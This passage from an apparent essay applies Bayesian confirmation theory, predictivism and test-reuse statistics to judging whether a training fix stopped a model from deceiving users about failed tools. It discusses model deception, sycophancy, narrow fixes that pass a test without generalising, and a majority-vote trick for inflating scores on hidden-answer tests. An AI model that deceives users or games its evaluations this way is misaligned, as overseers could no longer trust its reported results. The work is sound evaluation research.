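Suppose that after the clean score an observer gives a 30% chance to a broad fix, 40% to the narrow fix, 20% to blanket denial and 10% to memorised cases. The researchers run the scenarios with working tools, and the model correctly reports that it has finished. That rules out blanket denial and raises the chance of a broad fix to 30 / 80, or 37.5%. They then change the names and wording, and the model still passes. That rules out memorised cases and raises the chance of a broad fix to 30 / 70, or about 43%. These checks are sensible and easy to run, but they also raise the chance of the narrow fix in the same proportion,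 to 57%. More variations on failed tools won't distinguish it from a broad fix.

This example also exposes a weakness in Eva and Hartmann's formula. Throughout these checks, the observer knows that a narrow fix would explain the clean score, so A remains false. Their formula therefore leaves her confidence in a broad fix unchanged, although it should rise because two rival explanations have been ruled out. Their insight about rivals is sound, but A is too coarse to reflect the loss of some rivals while a strong one remains. Likelihood ratios handle such cases better.

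The word "available" also raises a difficulty. Sagrafena (2022), in *The Old Evidence Problem and the Inference to the Best Explanation*, connects solutions of this kind with inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever hypothesis explains the facts best. That practice can fail because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. Eva and Hartmann can reply that a long and unsuccessful search for alternatives is some reason to believe H, an argument that Hartmann and Sprenger analysed with Richard Dawid in 2015. The strength of that reason depends on how hard people have looked. Astronomers had studied Mercury's anomaly for half a century, whereas a developer may have spent only an afternoon looking for other explanations of M's clean score.

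In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn include a catch-all hypothesis that the true explanation is one nobody has thought of yet. When a scientist proposes a new theory, it splits off from the catch-all, which shrinks. The observer of M was overconfident when she divided all of her probability among four explanations. She should have reserved some for the possibility that the model passed for a reason not on her list.

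### Other measures of support, and divided belief

All these solutions accept that E supports H by raising its probability, or that it would have done so in other circumstances. David Christensen instead changed the way of measuring support. His measure, as Sprenger presents it, is:

support = P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)

In the earlier table, when E had a probability of 0.99, learning it raised the probability of H only from 0.20 to 0.202, so the usual measure puts the support at 0.002. Christensen's measure puts it at 0.202, because H entails E in that example and so has probability zero if E is false. The support no longer shrinks toward zero as E becomes more certain. If E is completely certain, however, calculating P(H given not-E) requires dividing by zero, so it may have no value. We could get a value by imagining that E was less certain, but that is Howson's first solution again,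 with the same problems.

The measure is not much use for M either. In the earlier example where the first version passes everything, the observer ends up assigning 70% to a narrow fix and 30% to a broad one, and assumes that neither kind could have failed. On Christensen's measure, the clean score then supports the narrow fix to degree 0.70 and the broad fix to degree 0.30. Each hypothesis gets credit equal to its whole current probability, although the score did nothing to separate them.

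Using the likelihood ratio alone to measure support has a different drawback, which Howson illustrates with a coin. In a slightly adapted version of his example, a fair-looking coin is tossed 100 times and produces some particular sequence of heads and tails. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives that sequence a minute probability. The hypothesis that the coin produced exactly that sequence and the moon is mostly green cheese makes the sequence certain, so the likelihood ratio enormously favours this second hypothesis. Similarly, "the model has learned exactly these 200 answers" predicts the clean score at least as well as a broad fix does, so assessors also need initial probabilities.

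Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson suggested giving a person two probability functions, one for her current beliefs and one for her judgments about what supports what. E can then be certain in the first and still count as evidence in the second. Fleisher objects that this would let E count as evidence without ever having confirmed anything, and proposes a more general kind of division, based on the fact that people use different beliefs for different tasks. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He did not notice the conflict because he never used all three beliefs at once. In Fleisher's view, a scientist evaluating a theory likewise sets up a separate fragment of her mind for the task. She leaves E out of that fragment but remains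 certain of it everywhere else.

This avoids asking what anyone would have believed in some other history, since the fragment is part of the scientist's actual state of mind. But she still has to decide what to remove along with E. If she believes both P and "if P then E", she has to give up at least one, and philosophers have not agreed on a rule for choosing. Fleisher accepts that several choices can be reasonable, as long as the scientist's basic standards for judging evidence stay similar across fragments. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about how strongly the same result supports the same hypothesis.

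A developer could instead tell an evaluator everything about how the researchers made M but withhold the final score, then ask her how probable a clean score would be if the fix were broad and if it were narrow. Her answers would be actual degrees of belief, so nobody would have to reconstruct what she would have thought without knowing the score.

### What a safety researcher would have to find out

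The solutions lead to different questions about M.

| Solution | Question for the researcher |
|---|---|
| Howson, leaving E out or using objective probabilities | How probable was a clean score from a narrow fix, given how we made M? |
| Garber, Jeffrey and Niiniluoto | What did the training change, and did we expect that explanation from the start? |
| Eva and Hartmann | What else could have produced the clean score? |
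| Christensen | How probable would a broad fix be if the model had failed? |
| Fleisher | What should an assessor set aside while judging the score? |

The answers sometimes conflict. Suppose the researchers discover that a broad fix, in which the model stopped hiding disappointing truths, would by itself explain all 200 passes. On a Garber-style view, this discovery could support the broad fix, provided they had not expected it. Eva and Hartmann would give it little weight, because a habit of admitting when a tool has failed would explain the passes just as well. They seem to be right about M. Researchers with time for only one of these questions should ask what else could have produced the score, then use likelihood ratios to judge how much the answer matters.

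One experiment would help with most of the questions. The researchers could repeat the training, replacing every example about a failed tool with one in which an assistant admits to something else unwelcome, such as a forgotten step or a wrong sum, and then rerun the same 200 scenarios. The new training would include no examples of admitting that a tool failed, so a model that had learned only a narrow fix would be unlikely to pass. If the model did pass, the likelihood ratio would be well above 1, the researchers would know more about what the training changes, and M's strongest rival explanation would be much less plausible.

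Strictly, that result would be about the newly trained model, not M. The developer could release the new model instead, or argue that M's training works in the same way, but that argument would need its own evidence.

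## Fitting a known case compared with predicting a new one

The researchers would learn a lot from a pass in the experiment with replaced training examples, even though they know the 200 scenarios almost by heart. M's own pass is weaker evidence because the researchers not only knew the scenarios but used them to build M.

In philosophy of science, a hypothesis accommodates data if someone built it to fit them, and predicts data if they played no part in building it. Predictivism is the view that predictions support a hypothesis more strongly than accommodations do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. Whewell argued that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, while Mill thought such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant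 vulgar".

### Three kinds of novelty

Predictivists have had trouble agreeing on what makes evidence new enough to count as a prediction. These are the main definitions:

- Temporal novelty: nobody knew the fact when the theorist built the theory.
- Problem-novelty: the fact was not part of the problem that the theorist was trying to solve.
- Use-novelty: the theorist did not use the fact in building the theory, whether or not anyone knew it.

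Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos required temporal novelty, which would mean that Mercury's orbit could not count as a prediction of general relativity. Elie Zahar proposed problem-novelty in 1973 to avoid this, and gave Mercury as his example, arguing that Einstein had not used its orbit. Michael Gardner later pointed out that this example illustrates use-novelty, a separate idea. Most recent writers have settled on use-novelty.

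The definitions also give different verdicts on cases that someone might use to test M.

| Case | Temporally novel? | Problem-novel? | Use-novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 200 scenarios | No | No | No |
| A user's complaint about a failed search, which the researchers had read but did not use | No | No | Yes |
| An old complaint that the model falsely claimed to have read a whole contract | No | Yes | Yes |
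| A failed-tool scenario that a tester invents after M's training ends | Yes | No | Yes |

The complaint about the failed search is a known case, but it is use-novel for M because nobody designed M around it. If the retrained model handles it honestly, though, a narrow fix would probably have done so too, since the case involves a failed tool. The same is true of the tester's scenario, even though it is new. The contract complaint is the oldest kind of evidence in the table, but it is the best test because the model has a different reason to deceive. Mario Alai's "functional novelty" captures this by requiring that evidence also be improbable on other grounds and differ in kind from the data used to build the theory.

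It can be hard to find out what designers used. Researchers who have read a complaint may unknowingly let it influence the training examples they write. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, suggest treating doubtful cases as accommodations, which loses little if accommodations also provide some evidence.

### The argument against M's pass

The case for discounting M's clean score can be set out in four steps:

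1. The 200 scenarios guided the design of M.
2. The researchers would have kept revising M until it passed them.
3. So M was likely to pass whether it was a broad fix or a narrow one.
4. So the pass is little evidence of which it is.

The scenarios guided some versions of M more than others. When the researchers wrote the first version, they knew the scenarios but had no results to learn from. That version's 140 passes are therefore closer to predictions than the passes that came after the researchers read transcripts of the failures. An assessor who is given only the final score can't tell the two kinds of passes apart.

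Whether the researchers would have kept trying depends on their plans and budget. A team that could afford only one training run would have reported whatever score it got. Even a team that keeps trying may not succeed, since the retrained Qwen model still often failed on its 400 known cases.

Revision weakens the evidence by giving narrow fixes more chances to pass. Suppose each version of a broad fix has a 90% chance of a clean score, and each version of a narrow fix has a 45% chance. After a single attempt, a clean score favours the broad fix by 2 to 1. Now suppose the researchers can make up to five independent attempts and stop when one succeeds. They are almost certain to get a clean score if their approach produces broad fixes, but they also have a 95% chance if it produces narrow ones. For an outsider who hears only that they succeeded, the clean score favours a broad fix by only about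 1.05 to 1.

The third step also assumes that a narrow fix can pass all the cases. This is plausible for M, because the scenarios share a plot and one habit of confessing covers them all. If the scenarios had also included unread contracts, wrong sums and forgotten steps, a narrow fix would have needed a separate patch for each, and the researchers might have run out of time or ideas. The argument is much stronger against M than against a technique whose designers revised it on a varied set of cases.

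If all this is right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the fourth step follows. But that step concerns only the choice between a broad fix and a narrow one. Some philosophers have drawn a more sweeping conclusion.

### Giere's claim and Howson's urn

Ronald Giere held that facts give no support to a hypothesis built to fit them, because those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". On this view, which philosophers call the null support thesis, M's final score would not even be evidence that the training did anything.

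Howson (1990) gave a simple counterexample in *Fitting your theory to the facts*. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose we draw a ticket, note its colour and put it back 1,000 times, and 620 of the draws are black. We might then propose that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. We built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, and the draws support it very well. A standard statistical method would give this range, and ranges calculated this way contain the true share about 95% of the time.

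Giere was right that we would have found some hypothesis to fit the draws, however they came out. But the draws still tested the one we proposed, because if only 30% of the tickets were black, we would almost certainly not have drawn 620 black ones. Deborah Mayo traces the mistake to the phrase "no matter what". Building a hypothesis from data guarantees that it will fit whatever the data are, but not that it would fit even if it were false.

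Mayo's example is the average score of a class on the SAT, an American school test. A teacher calculates the average from the students' scores. The resulting claim could hardly have fitted those scores if it were false, even though the teacher used them to construct it. In Mayo's terms, the claim has passed a severe test, meaning a test that it would probably have failed if it were false.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out another absurd consequence of the null support thesis. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a long series of results, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more while keeping its fit with the rest. Because she designed the new hypothesis to fit all of the results, the thesis implies that none of them support it and that the less accurate original has far more support. Likewise, if a developer made a small change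 to a well-tested alignment technique to deal with one new failure, none of the earlier tests would support the modified technique.

In Mayo's terms, the 200 scenarios are a severe test of the claim that M fixes these cases, but not of the claim that M is a broad fix.

### How many free choices the designers had

Not every hypothesis built from data is as well supported as Howson's. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations. But with so many pairs, some were likely to correlate highly by chance, so a researcher who picked those out afterwards and announced them as discoveries would have had poor evidence for them.

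The urn example leaves almost no room for this sort of selection, because we already know how the draws work and have only one number left to find. Douglas and Magnus borrow an even simpler example from an earlier paper. Marsha measures a desk with a tape, reads off 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Nobody would tell her to ignore that measurement just because she formed her belief after making it.

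The philosopher John Worrall describes such cases using free parameters, quantities that a theory leaves open until someone measures them. The theory that light is a wave does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can work it out by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. Worrall thinks those bands support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength only if we already have other reasons to think that light is a wave. Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory predicts the bands for other arrangements of slits and obstacles, and if those predictions are correct, they support the wave theory itself.

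An alignment technique could also have very few free choices. Suppose a developer could choose only how heavily training penalises false statements, and had just five settings. It tries all five on 200 failures with many different plots, and one setting removes every failure. This is accommodation, because the developer chose that setting by looking at the results. But five settings leave little room to tailor a fix to 200 varied cases, so the result would be good evidence that the penalty works more widely.

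M's researchers had far more freedom, because they wrote their own training examples and could add as many as they liked about any scenario that still failed. Data used to fit a hypothesis support it well when the designers had few free choices and good reasons to trust the general approach. Statisticians have calculated limits on how much a given amount of choice can inflate a score, but the choices that went into M are hard to count.

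### Why a hypothesis's history could matter

Several philosophers think it doesn't matter how someone built a hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought it appeals to people because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it. That reason makes the hypothesis more credible, and would do so equally if the data had come first. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions do not seem relevant to how well the evidence supports the theory.

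This is clearly right in one respect. If two developers produce exactly the same model, one after three rounds of revision and the other at the first attempt, the two copies will have the same tendencies in every future conversation.

Most predictivists now accept the point and defend a weaker view, that a successful prediction is a sign of some other good quality we may not be able to see directly. If researchers could inspect M and see that it was a broad fix, they would not need to ask how it was made. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, calls such qualities "epistemically opaque", and the breadth of a fix is among the most opaque of them.

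#### Maher's coin-flipper

In Patrick Maher's best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, which come out in no apparent order, then recites the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses before any happen. Their first 99 predictions turn out to be correct, and their prediction for the 100th is also heads. Both people now hold the same hypothesis about all 100 tosses, and the same 99 results fit it, but almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss.

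Maher's explanation is that the forecaster probably has a reliable method, even if we can't imagine what it is. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 634 billion billion billion. Even if we had started out thinking there was only a one in a trillion chance that she had a reliable method, the odds in favour of her having one would now be more than 600 million billion to 1. The person who recited the tosses has given us no comparable reason to trust his method.

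The number of people guessing also matters. If a thousand people each guess ten tosses, we should expect about one to get all ten right by luck. The philosopher Eric Barnes made a similar objection to Maher by imagining a community of coin-flip forecasters. If many teams try to fix a failure and only the successful ones publish, a reader should discount the successes for the same reason.

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Both people now expect tails next, and we trust them about equally, although one predicted the tosses and the other watched them. Lange concludes that what matters is whether something connects the separate results, so that success on some is a reason to expect success on the rest. Correctly predicting a jumbled sequence suggests a connection we can't see, but we don't need a prediction to see the pattern in an alternating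 one.

M's 200 passes also have an obvious pattern, so it is reasonable to expect the model to pass a 201st scenario with the same plot. It is less clear how the model would do on other plots, because the passes are consistent with both a broad fix that would cover the unread contract and a narrow one that would not.

#### Overfitting

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a more specific reason to distrust accommodation. Measurements contain random errors, so a good theory should not fit them perfectly. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through almost every point on a graph, but it will have overfitted the data, meaning that it follows the errors as well as the real pattern, and it will usually predict the next point badly.

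Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is some evidence that she has not overfitted. But if both propose the same theory, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie did not.

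It also makes no difference if we can measure the risk of overfitting directly. One way to do this is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data:

score = log of the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

For example, suppose this logarithm is −40 for a family with 3 adjustable parameters and −35 for a family with 12. The scores are −43 and −47, so the simpler family should predict better even though it fits the existing data less well. Anyone can calculate these scores without knowing the history of either theory.

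Lee objects to Hitchcock and Sober's claim that successful prediction is evidence against overfitting. The claim depends on two inequalities between probabilities, and Lee sees no good reason to believe the second. The objection has some force for alignment techniques, because it is unclear how often developers who revise against known cases end up with narrow fixes. An assessor needs evidence about that and shouldn't just assume that Annie overfitted.

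Douglas and Magnus raise a different difficulty. The Akaike criterion needs a count of adjustable parameters, and scientists can lower the count by writing some values into the theory in advance and no longer calling them adjustable. Broad explanatory theories may have no sensible count. M has no obvious count either, since each sentence in its training examples could have been different. When nobody can calculate the risk of overfitting, successful predictions remain one of the few signs that overfitting has not happened.

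### Hypotheses too short to rig

We can also avoid asking about history by looking at the length of the hypothesis. Dr. Bad's list of planetary observations is suspicious because it is long. General relativity fits in a few equations, which are too short to contain a hidden table of Mercury's positions. So perhaps we can trust a short hypothesis that fits the facts, even if its author already knew them.

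The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defended a mathematical version of this idea, in which the length of a hypothesis is measured in bits (binary digits) and each extra bit halves its initial probability. Suppose a cheat adds the answers to ten yes-or-no questions to his theory, which previously gave each answer a 50% chance. The probability the theory gives to all ten answers rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1. But the theory is also ten bits longer, which divides its initial probability by 1,024. The two changes cancel, so he gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody finds out that he did.

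This works less well in mathematics, where a short program can produce an endless list of answers. Someone who claimed to have discovered a new pattern in the prime numbers could have hidden a standard method for calculating them in the program, and no one could tell from its length. The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language it is written in.

Shortness is good protection against Dr. Bad's kind of cheating, but alignment techniques face the more basic problem that a short rule can still be narrow. M itself is long, because it includes all of its training examples, but suppose the developer had just added an instruction to every conversation: "Admit it whenever a tool has failed." These seven words could not contain separate answers to 200 scenarios, so if the model then passed, we could rule out memorisation. But the instruction would still be a narrow fix, which covers all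 200 scenarios because they are so alike.

*What is overfitting?*, an abstract about machine learning, similarly treats simplicity as a stand-in for other support that is harder to measure. It concludes that preferring the simpler model makes sense when everything else is equal, which is difficult to establish for a trained model.

### An advantage of known failures

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because scientists who have announced a prediction may be tempted to make the data agree with it. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, for example, invented results that matched accepted theories for experiments he had never carried out. Scientists who gather their data before they have a hypothesis have no reason to do this, because they can honestly fit the hypothesis to the data.

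The geneticist Gregor Mendel's theory predicted that certain traits in peas would appear in a ratio of 3 to 1, and he reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought someone had tampered with Mendel's results because they agreed with the theory too well, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel. Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% knew of colleagues who had.

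Dellsén uses the same formula as Eva and Hartmann, but to allow for doubt about whether the reported data are accurate. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they are not. If the scientist accommodated the data, we might be 95% confident that they are accurate, and the hypothesis would have a probability of 0.77. If she predicted them and we were only 85% confident, it would be 0.71. This advantage of accommodation disappears for someone who gathered the data herself, and it is small when others can easily check the data. Dellsén also accepts that prediction may have advantages that outweigh it.

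In alignment, this applies most clearly to failures that happened in public. Users found in 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, when nobody had yet proposed a remedy. Designers who then tried to fix that behaviour could not have invented the failure to suit their fix. By contrast, a developer that writes a new test for a finished technique can choose a problem that it already expects the technique to solve.

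But this protection applies only to the report of the failure, not to the report that the technique passed. The developer reports the pass after building the technique, when it hopes for a good result, so it has the same temptations as a scientist with a prediction to defend. It might choose a lenient grader, drop awkward scenarios or publish only the best of several runs. Public cases help here because outsiders can rerun them. For someone who does not trust the developer, a pass on public cases that others have repeated may be stronger evidence than a pass on a secret new test.

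### Using the same data twice in climate science

Climate scientists have argued over a practical version of these questions for decades. Some quantities in their models are uncertain, and modellers often adjust, or tune, them until the output matches past observations. One example is the effect of aerosols, small particles in the air that come partly from industry. Aerosols cool the climate overall, but scientists know too little about their effect on clouds to calculate the cooling from physics alone.

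The dispute is over whether matching past temperatures counts as any evidence for a climate model that was tuned to them. The fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, states that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation". Steele and Werndl (2013) reply in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that, on a Bayesian view, scientists can properly use the same data both to tune a model and to evaluate it.

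They illustrate this with two families of equations, one for straight lines and one for curves. Each has two adjustable numbers that can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes 16 versions per family. To judge a whole family, we average the probability of the data over all its versions, giving more weight to any that were more plausible beforehand. Suppose all the versions were equally plausible. One line and four curves each give the data a probability of 0.32, and the other versions give it almost none. The averages are then 0.02 for lines and 0.08 for curves, so the data favour curves by 4 to 1. They also leave only 4 of the 16 curves plausible. The best line fits as well as the best curve, but the family of lines does worse because only one of its versions fits well, compared with four of the curves.

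Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared models of the warming of the past two and a half centuries. Some models included both natural and human influences on the climate, and others only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann varied the aerosol effect and how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and the versions that best matched the temperature record all included both kinds of influence. The same record therefore supported these models over the human-only ones and narrowed the likely range of the aerosol effect from between 0 and −3 watts per square metre to between 0 and −1.5.

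Using data for two purposes is different from counting them twice. Steele and Werndl give the example of a detective who finds an expensive earring at a murder scene and concludes that a rich visitor is the most likely killer. She can't then cite the earring again as further evidence against the visitor. An assessor of M would make this mistake if she was already optimistic because the developer had told her about the clean score, and then became more confident when she saw the same score in the developer's report.

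Past data may also be a poor guide to the future, whether or not anyone has tuned a model to them. Some climate scientists argue that the world is heading for conditions it has never been in, where processes that today's models leave out could become important. Others think that past temperatures still help narrow down what is likely to happen. Holding back some of the past data for testing would not settle this disagreement, because those data would come from the same past conditions.

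Frisch defends a weak form of predictivism against Steele and Werndl. He argues that successful predictions can be better evidence for a climate model than a fit its makers got by tuning, because they can reveal good qualities that are hard to detect otherwise. How much the makers tuned therefore matters. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, disputes a claim that nearly every model has been tuned precisely to the twentieth century. It points out that a large set of models gave anything from 0.25 to 1.17 °C of warming for that century, much too wide a range for precise tuning.

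Steele and Werndl's method works when scientists can list the versions of each family and say how plausible each was beforehand. Physics helps them do this for aerosols, whose effect has a real value that tuning is meant to find. M's researchers were changing the model until it passed, with no true value to find, and nobody has a list of all the narrow fixes they might have reached. Frisch therefore seems closer to the truth about M, although Steele and Werndl are right that using the 200 scenarios in M's design does not make the results worthless.

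*The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) also discusses cross-validation, which gets some of the benefits of prediction from data that scientists already have. Scientists leave out one or more data points, fit the model to the rest and check how well it predicts the missing ones, then repeat this with different points left out. They use every point to fit some versions of the model and to test others, but they never test a version on a point they used to fit it. *Model-Selection Theory*, also by Steele and Werndl, therefore says that unused data has special value, but that it is too crude to conclude from this that nobody may use data twice.

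The developer of M could do something similar by dividing its scenarios into five groups of 40. Five teams would each design a fix using four of the groups, then test it on the fifth, which they had not seen. This would be expensive, and the teams would have to be new to the scenarios. Good scores would show that this way of designing fixes works on unseen scenarios of the same kind, not just on memorised ones. But cross-validation estimates performance only on new cases that resemble the old ones. Since a tool fails in all 200 scenarios, all five teams could get perfect scores with fixes that work only when a tool fails.

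## How choosing and reusing test cases inflates results

A narrow fix would satisfy a developer that cared only about failed tools, but M's 200 passes may overstate how well it handles even those. The developer kept the scenarios because the model had failed in them and then tested successive versions of M on them, and either practice can raise a score without improving the model.

### Cases chosen because the model failed

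A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some failures are partly due to chance. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts and a model that misbehaves 5% of the time on each of them. One run produces about 50 failures. The developer collects those 50 prompts, applies a remedy that has no effect, and runs them again. The model still has a 5% chance of misbehaving on each prompt, so it now fails about 2.5 times on average, and the remedy appears to have removed 95% of the failures.

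Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If we select cases for an extreme result that was partly due to chance, the next result will usually be closer to the average. The effect is weaker when some of the failures are consistent. Suppose the model always fails on 20 of the 1,000 prompts and fails 3% of the time on the rest. The first run produces about 49 failures, and rerunning the prompts that failed produces about 21, so a useless remedy would still seem to have removed more than half of the failures.

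The solution is to rerun the untreated model on the selected prompts and compare it with the treated one, ignoring the run used to select them. Suppose a remedy halves the 5% failure rate. On the 50 selected prompts, the untreated model would fail about 2.5 times and the treated model about 1.25 times, too few failures to tell the two models apart. If the developer ran each prompt 40 times, the totals would be about 100 and 50. The developer would then see the real improvement of 50%, whereas comparing the treated model with the original 50 failures would have suggested 97.5%.

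This check could show that M made the model more deceptive. Suppose the developer found its 200 scenarios by trying 4,000, and the original model had a 5% chance of deceiving the user in each. That model would deceive the user only about 10 times if the developer reran it on the 200. The first version of M left 60 deceptions, so it would have made the model about six times as deceptive. But if the original model deceives the user in nearly all 200 scenarios again, the improvement is real.

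The same mistake is possible at every round of revision. M's second version failed in 12 of 200 scenarios. Suppose it had a 6% chance of failing in each. If the researchers had made a revision that changed nothing and rerun only those 12 scenarios, they would have had a 48% chance of seeing no failures. Instead, they reran all 200, where the chance of seeing no failures without any improvement would have been less than 1 in 200,000.

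The effect is largest for rare failures. If the chance of failure on each of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts were as small as the rate of the rare misbehaviour the company measured in GPT-5.4, the old model would probably not fail once when rerun on 200 prompts it had failed before. Some prompts are surely riskier than others, but only rerunning the old model can show by how much.

Developers can also keep collecting new failures as their models improve, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress on tests built this way can stall after a few rounds.

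### How far off a score can be

Reusing a test causes a separate problem, which depends on how many techniques the researchers try and how they choose them. Suppose the test cases are a random sample of the situations that matter, and the researchers settle on k techniques before they see any results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about machine learning competitions, give the standard bound for a test with n cases:

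chance that any of the k scores is off by more than e ≤ 2k × exp(−2e²n)

For one technique and 200 cases, the right-hand side is 5% when e is about 0.10, so we can be 95% confident that the technique's true pass rate is within 10 percentage points of its score. For 150 techniques, roughly the number to choose from in Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, the margin grows only to 15 percentage points.

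The margin can be much larger if researchers use earlier results to decide what to test next (adaptive reuse). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst-case error of around √(k/n), ignoring a constant factor.

| | 200 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One technique, fixed in advance | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 150 techniques, fixed in advance | 0.15 | 0.021 |
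| 150 techniques, chosen adaptively (worst case) | 0.87 | 0.12 |

An error of 0.87 is compatible with almost any true pass rate, so for 200 cases the worst-case bound guarantees nothing.

A clean score allows a tighter limit on a technique's failure rate. A technique that fails with probability p passes 200 random cases with probability (1 − p)^200. If the researchers had chosen one technique in advance and it passed all 200, they could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1.5% of the time. If they had chosen 150 techniques in advance and one of them passed all 200, the limit for that technique would be 3.9%.

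### The best of 150

The highest score among many techniques tends to overstate the winner's true pass rate, even when nobody has adapted the techniques to the test cases. Suppose 150 techniques all have a true pass rate of 50% and independent results. On 200 cases, their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the 150 scores will be about 59% on average, or 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. On 200 new cases, the winner would average 50%.

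The same thing happens with techniques that nearly always work. If each of the 150 techniques fails 2% of the time, any one of them has less than a 2% chance of passing all 200 cases, but there is a 93% chance that at least one will. A developer that reported only that one would appear to have eliminated the failure, although the model would still fail in about one of every 50 cases. This is a form of the overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober describe, because the technique came out ahead by chance on these particular cases.

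### Combining lucky guesses

The worst case comes from a simple trick that works on tests with hidden answers. Suppose a competition has 200 yes-or-no questions. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 150 sets of random answers and sees the score of each. The competitor then keeps the sets that scored above 50%, about half of them, and answers each question by majority vote among those.

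Each of these sets is right on about 53% of the questions, because the competitor kept only sets that happened to score above 50%. The vote adds up these small advantages, and with 75 sets it gets about 69% right. If the competitor also reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and adds those sets to the vote, the score rises to about 75%. On new questions, the same method would get 50%.

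People can do something like this without meaning to cheat. Mania and colleagues compare the trick to the common practice of combining whichever models did well on a test. Alignment researchers might try 150 kinds of training example one at a time, keep every kind that raised the score slightly, and train on all of them together. The combined technique could score well on the test even if most of the kinds had raised the score only by chance.

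Reusing a test set can inflate results even when the set is large. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label, and put half of them in a holdout set. Their simulated analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data. They add that cross-validation would not have prevented this.

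Their experiment follows a 1983 simulation in which the statistician David Freedman selected promising variables from pure noise, tested them on the same data and got statistically significant results. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) concludes from this that standard significance tests don't account for all the other analyses a researcher could have run.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst-case error from reusing a test set is smaller when questions have many possible answers than when they are yes-or-no.

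### Limiting what researchers learn from a test

Adaptive reuse is dangerous because every result gives the researchers some information about the particular test cases. Dwork and colleagues derive a bound from the description length of that information, which is the space needed to write it down. Suppose any technique fixed in advance has at most a probability b of getting a misleading score. If the researchers could have seen N different sets of results, they could have chosen at most N different techniques, one for each set. The probability that the chosen technique gets a misleading score is then at most N × b, because the chance that any of these techniques gets one is at most the sum of their individual chances.

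M's researchers tested two versions before the final one. If they had seen only the totals, 60 and 12, there would have been 201 × 201 = 40,401 possible pairs. No failures on 200 randomly chosen scenarios would then still give 95% confidence that M fails less than 6.6% of the time in scenarios of that kind. But they also read the transcripts. Even a list of which scenarios failed can take 2^200 forms, and with that much information the bound can't rule out a failure rate of 50%, though M's actual rate may be far lower.

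#### Pass or fail only

One way to keep N small is to tell researchers only whether each attempt passed. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes this for scientists who will stop once they have confirmed one or a few hypotheses. They can study one part of their data as much as they like, but get only a yes or no from the rest.

Until an attempt succeeds, the researchers learn only that every attempt so far has failed. They could therefore have listed the whole sequence of techniques in advance by assuming that each would fail. For 150 attempts at a clean score on 200 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3.9%, the same as for 150 techniques fixed in advance. M's researchers could have used this method if they had kept a second set of scenarios hidden and read transcripts only from the first.

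#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted a public ranking that competitors could not climb by luck. Their method, the Ladder, handles each new entry in three steps:

1. Score the entry on the hidden cases.
2. If it beats the competitor's best score so far by more than a set margin, publish its score, rounded, and record it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

The majority-vote trick requires knowing which random guesses scored slightly above average, and the Ladder hides such small differences. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of ranking, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder had only a small bias. On real entries from a competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method.

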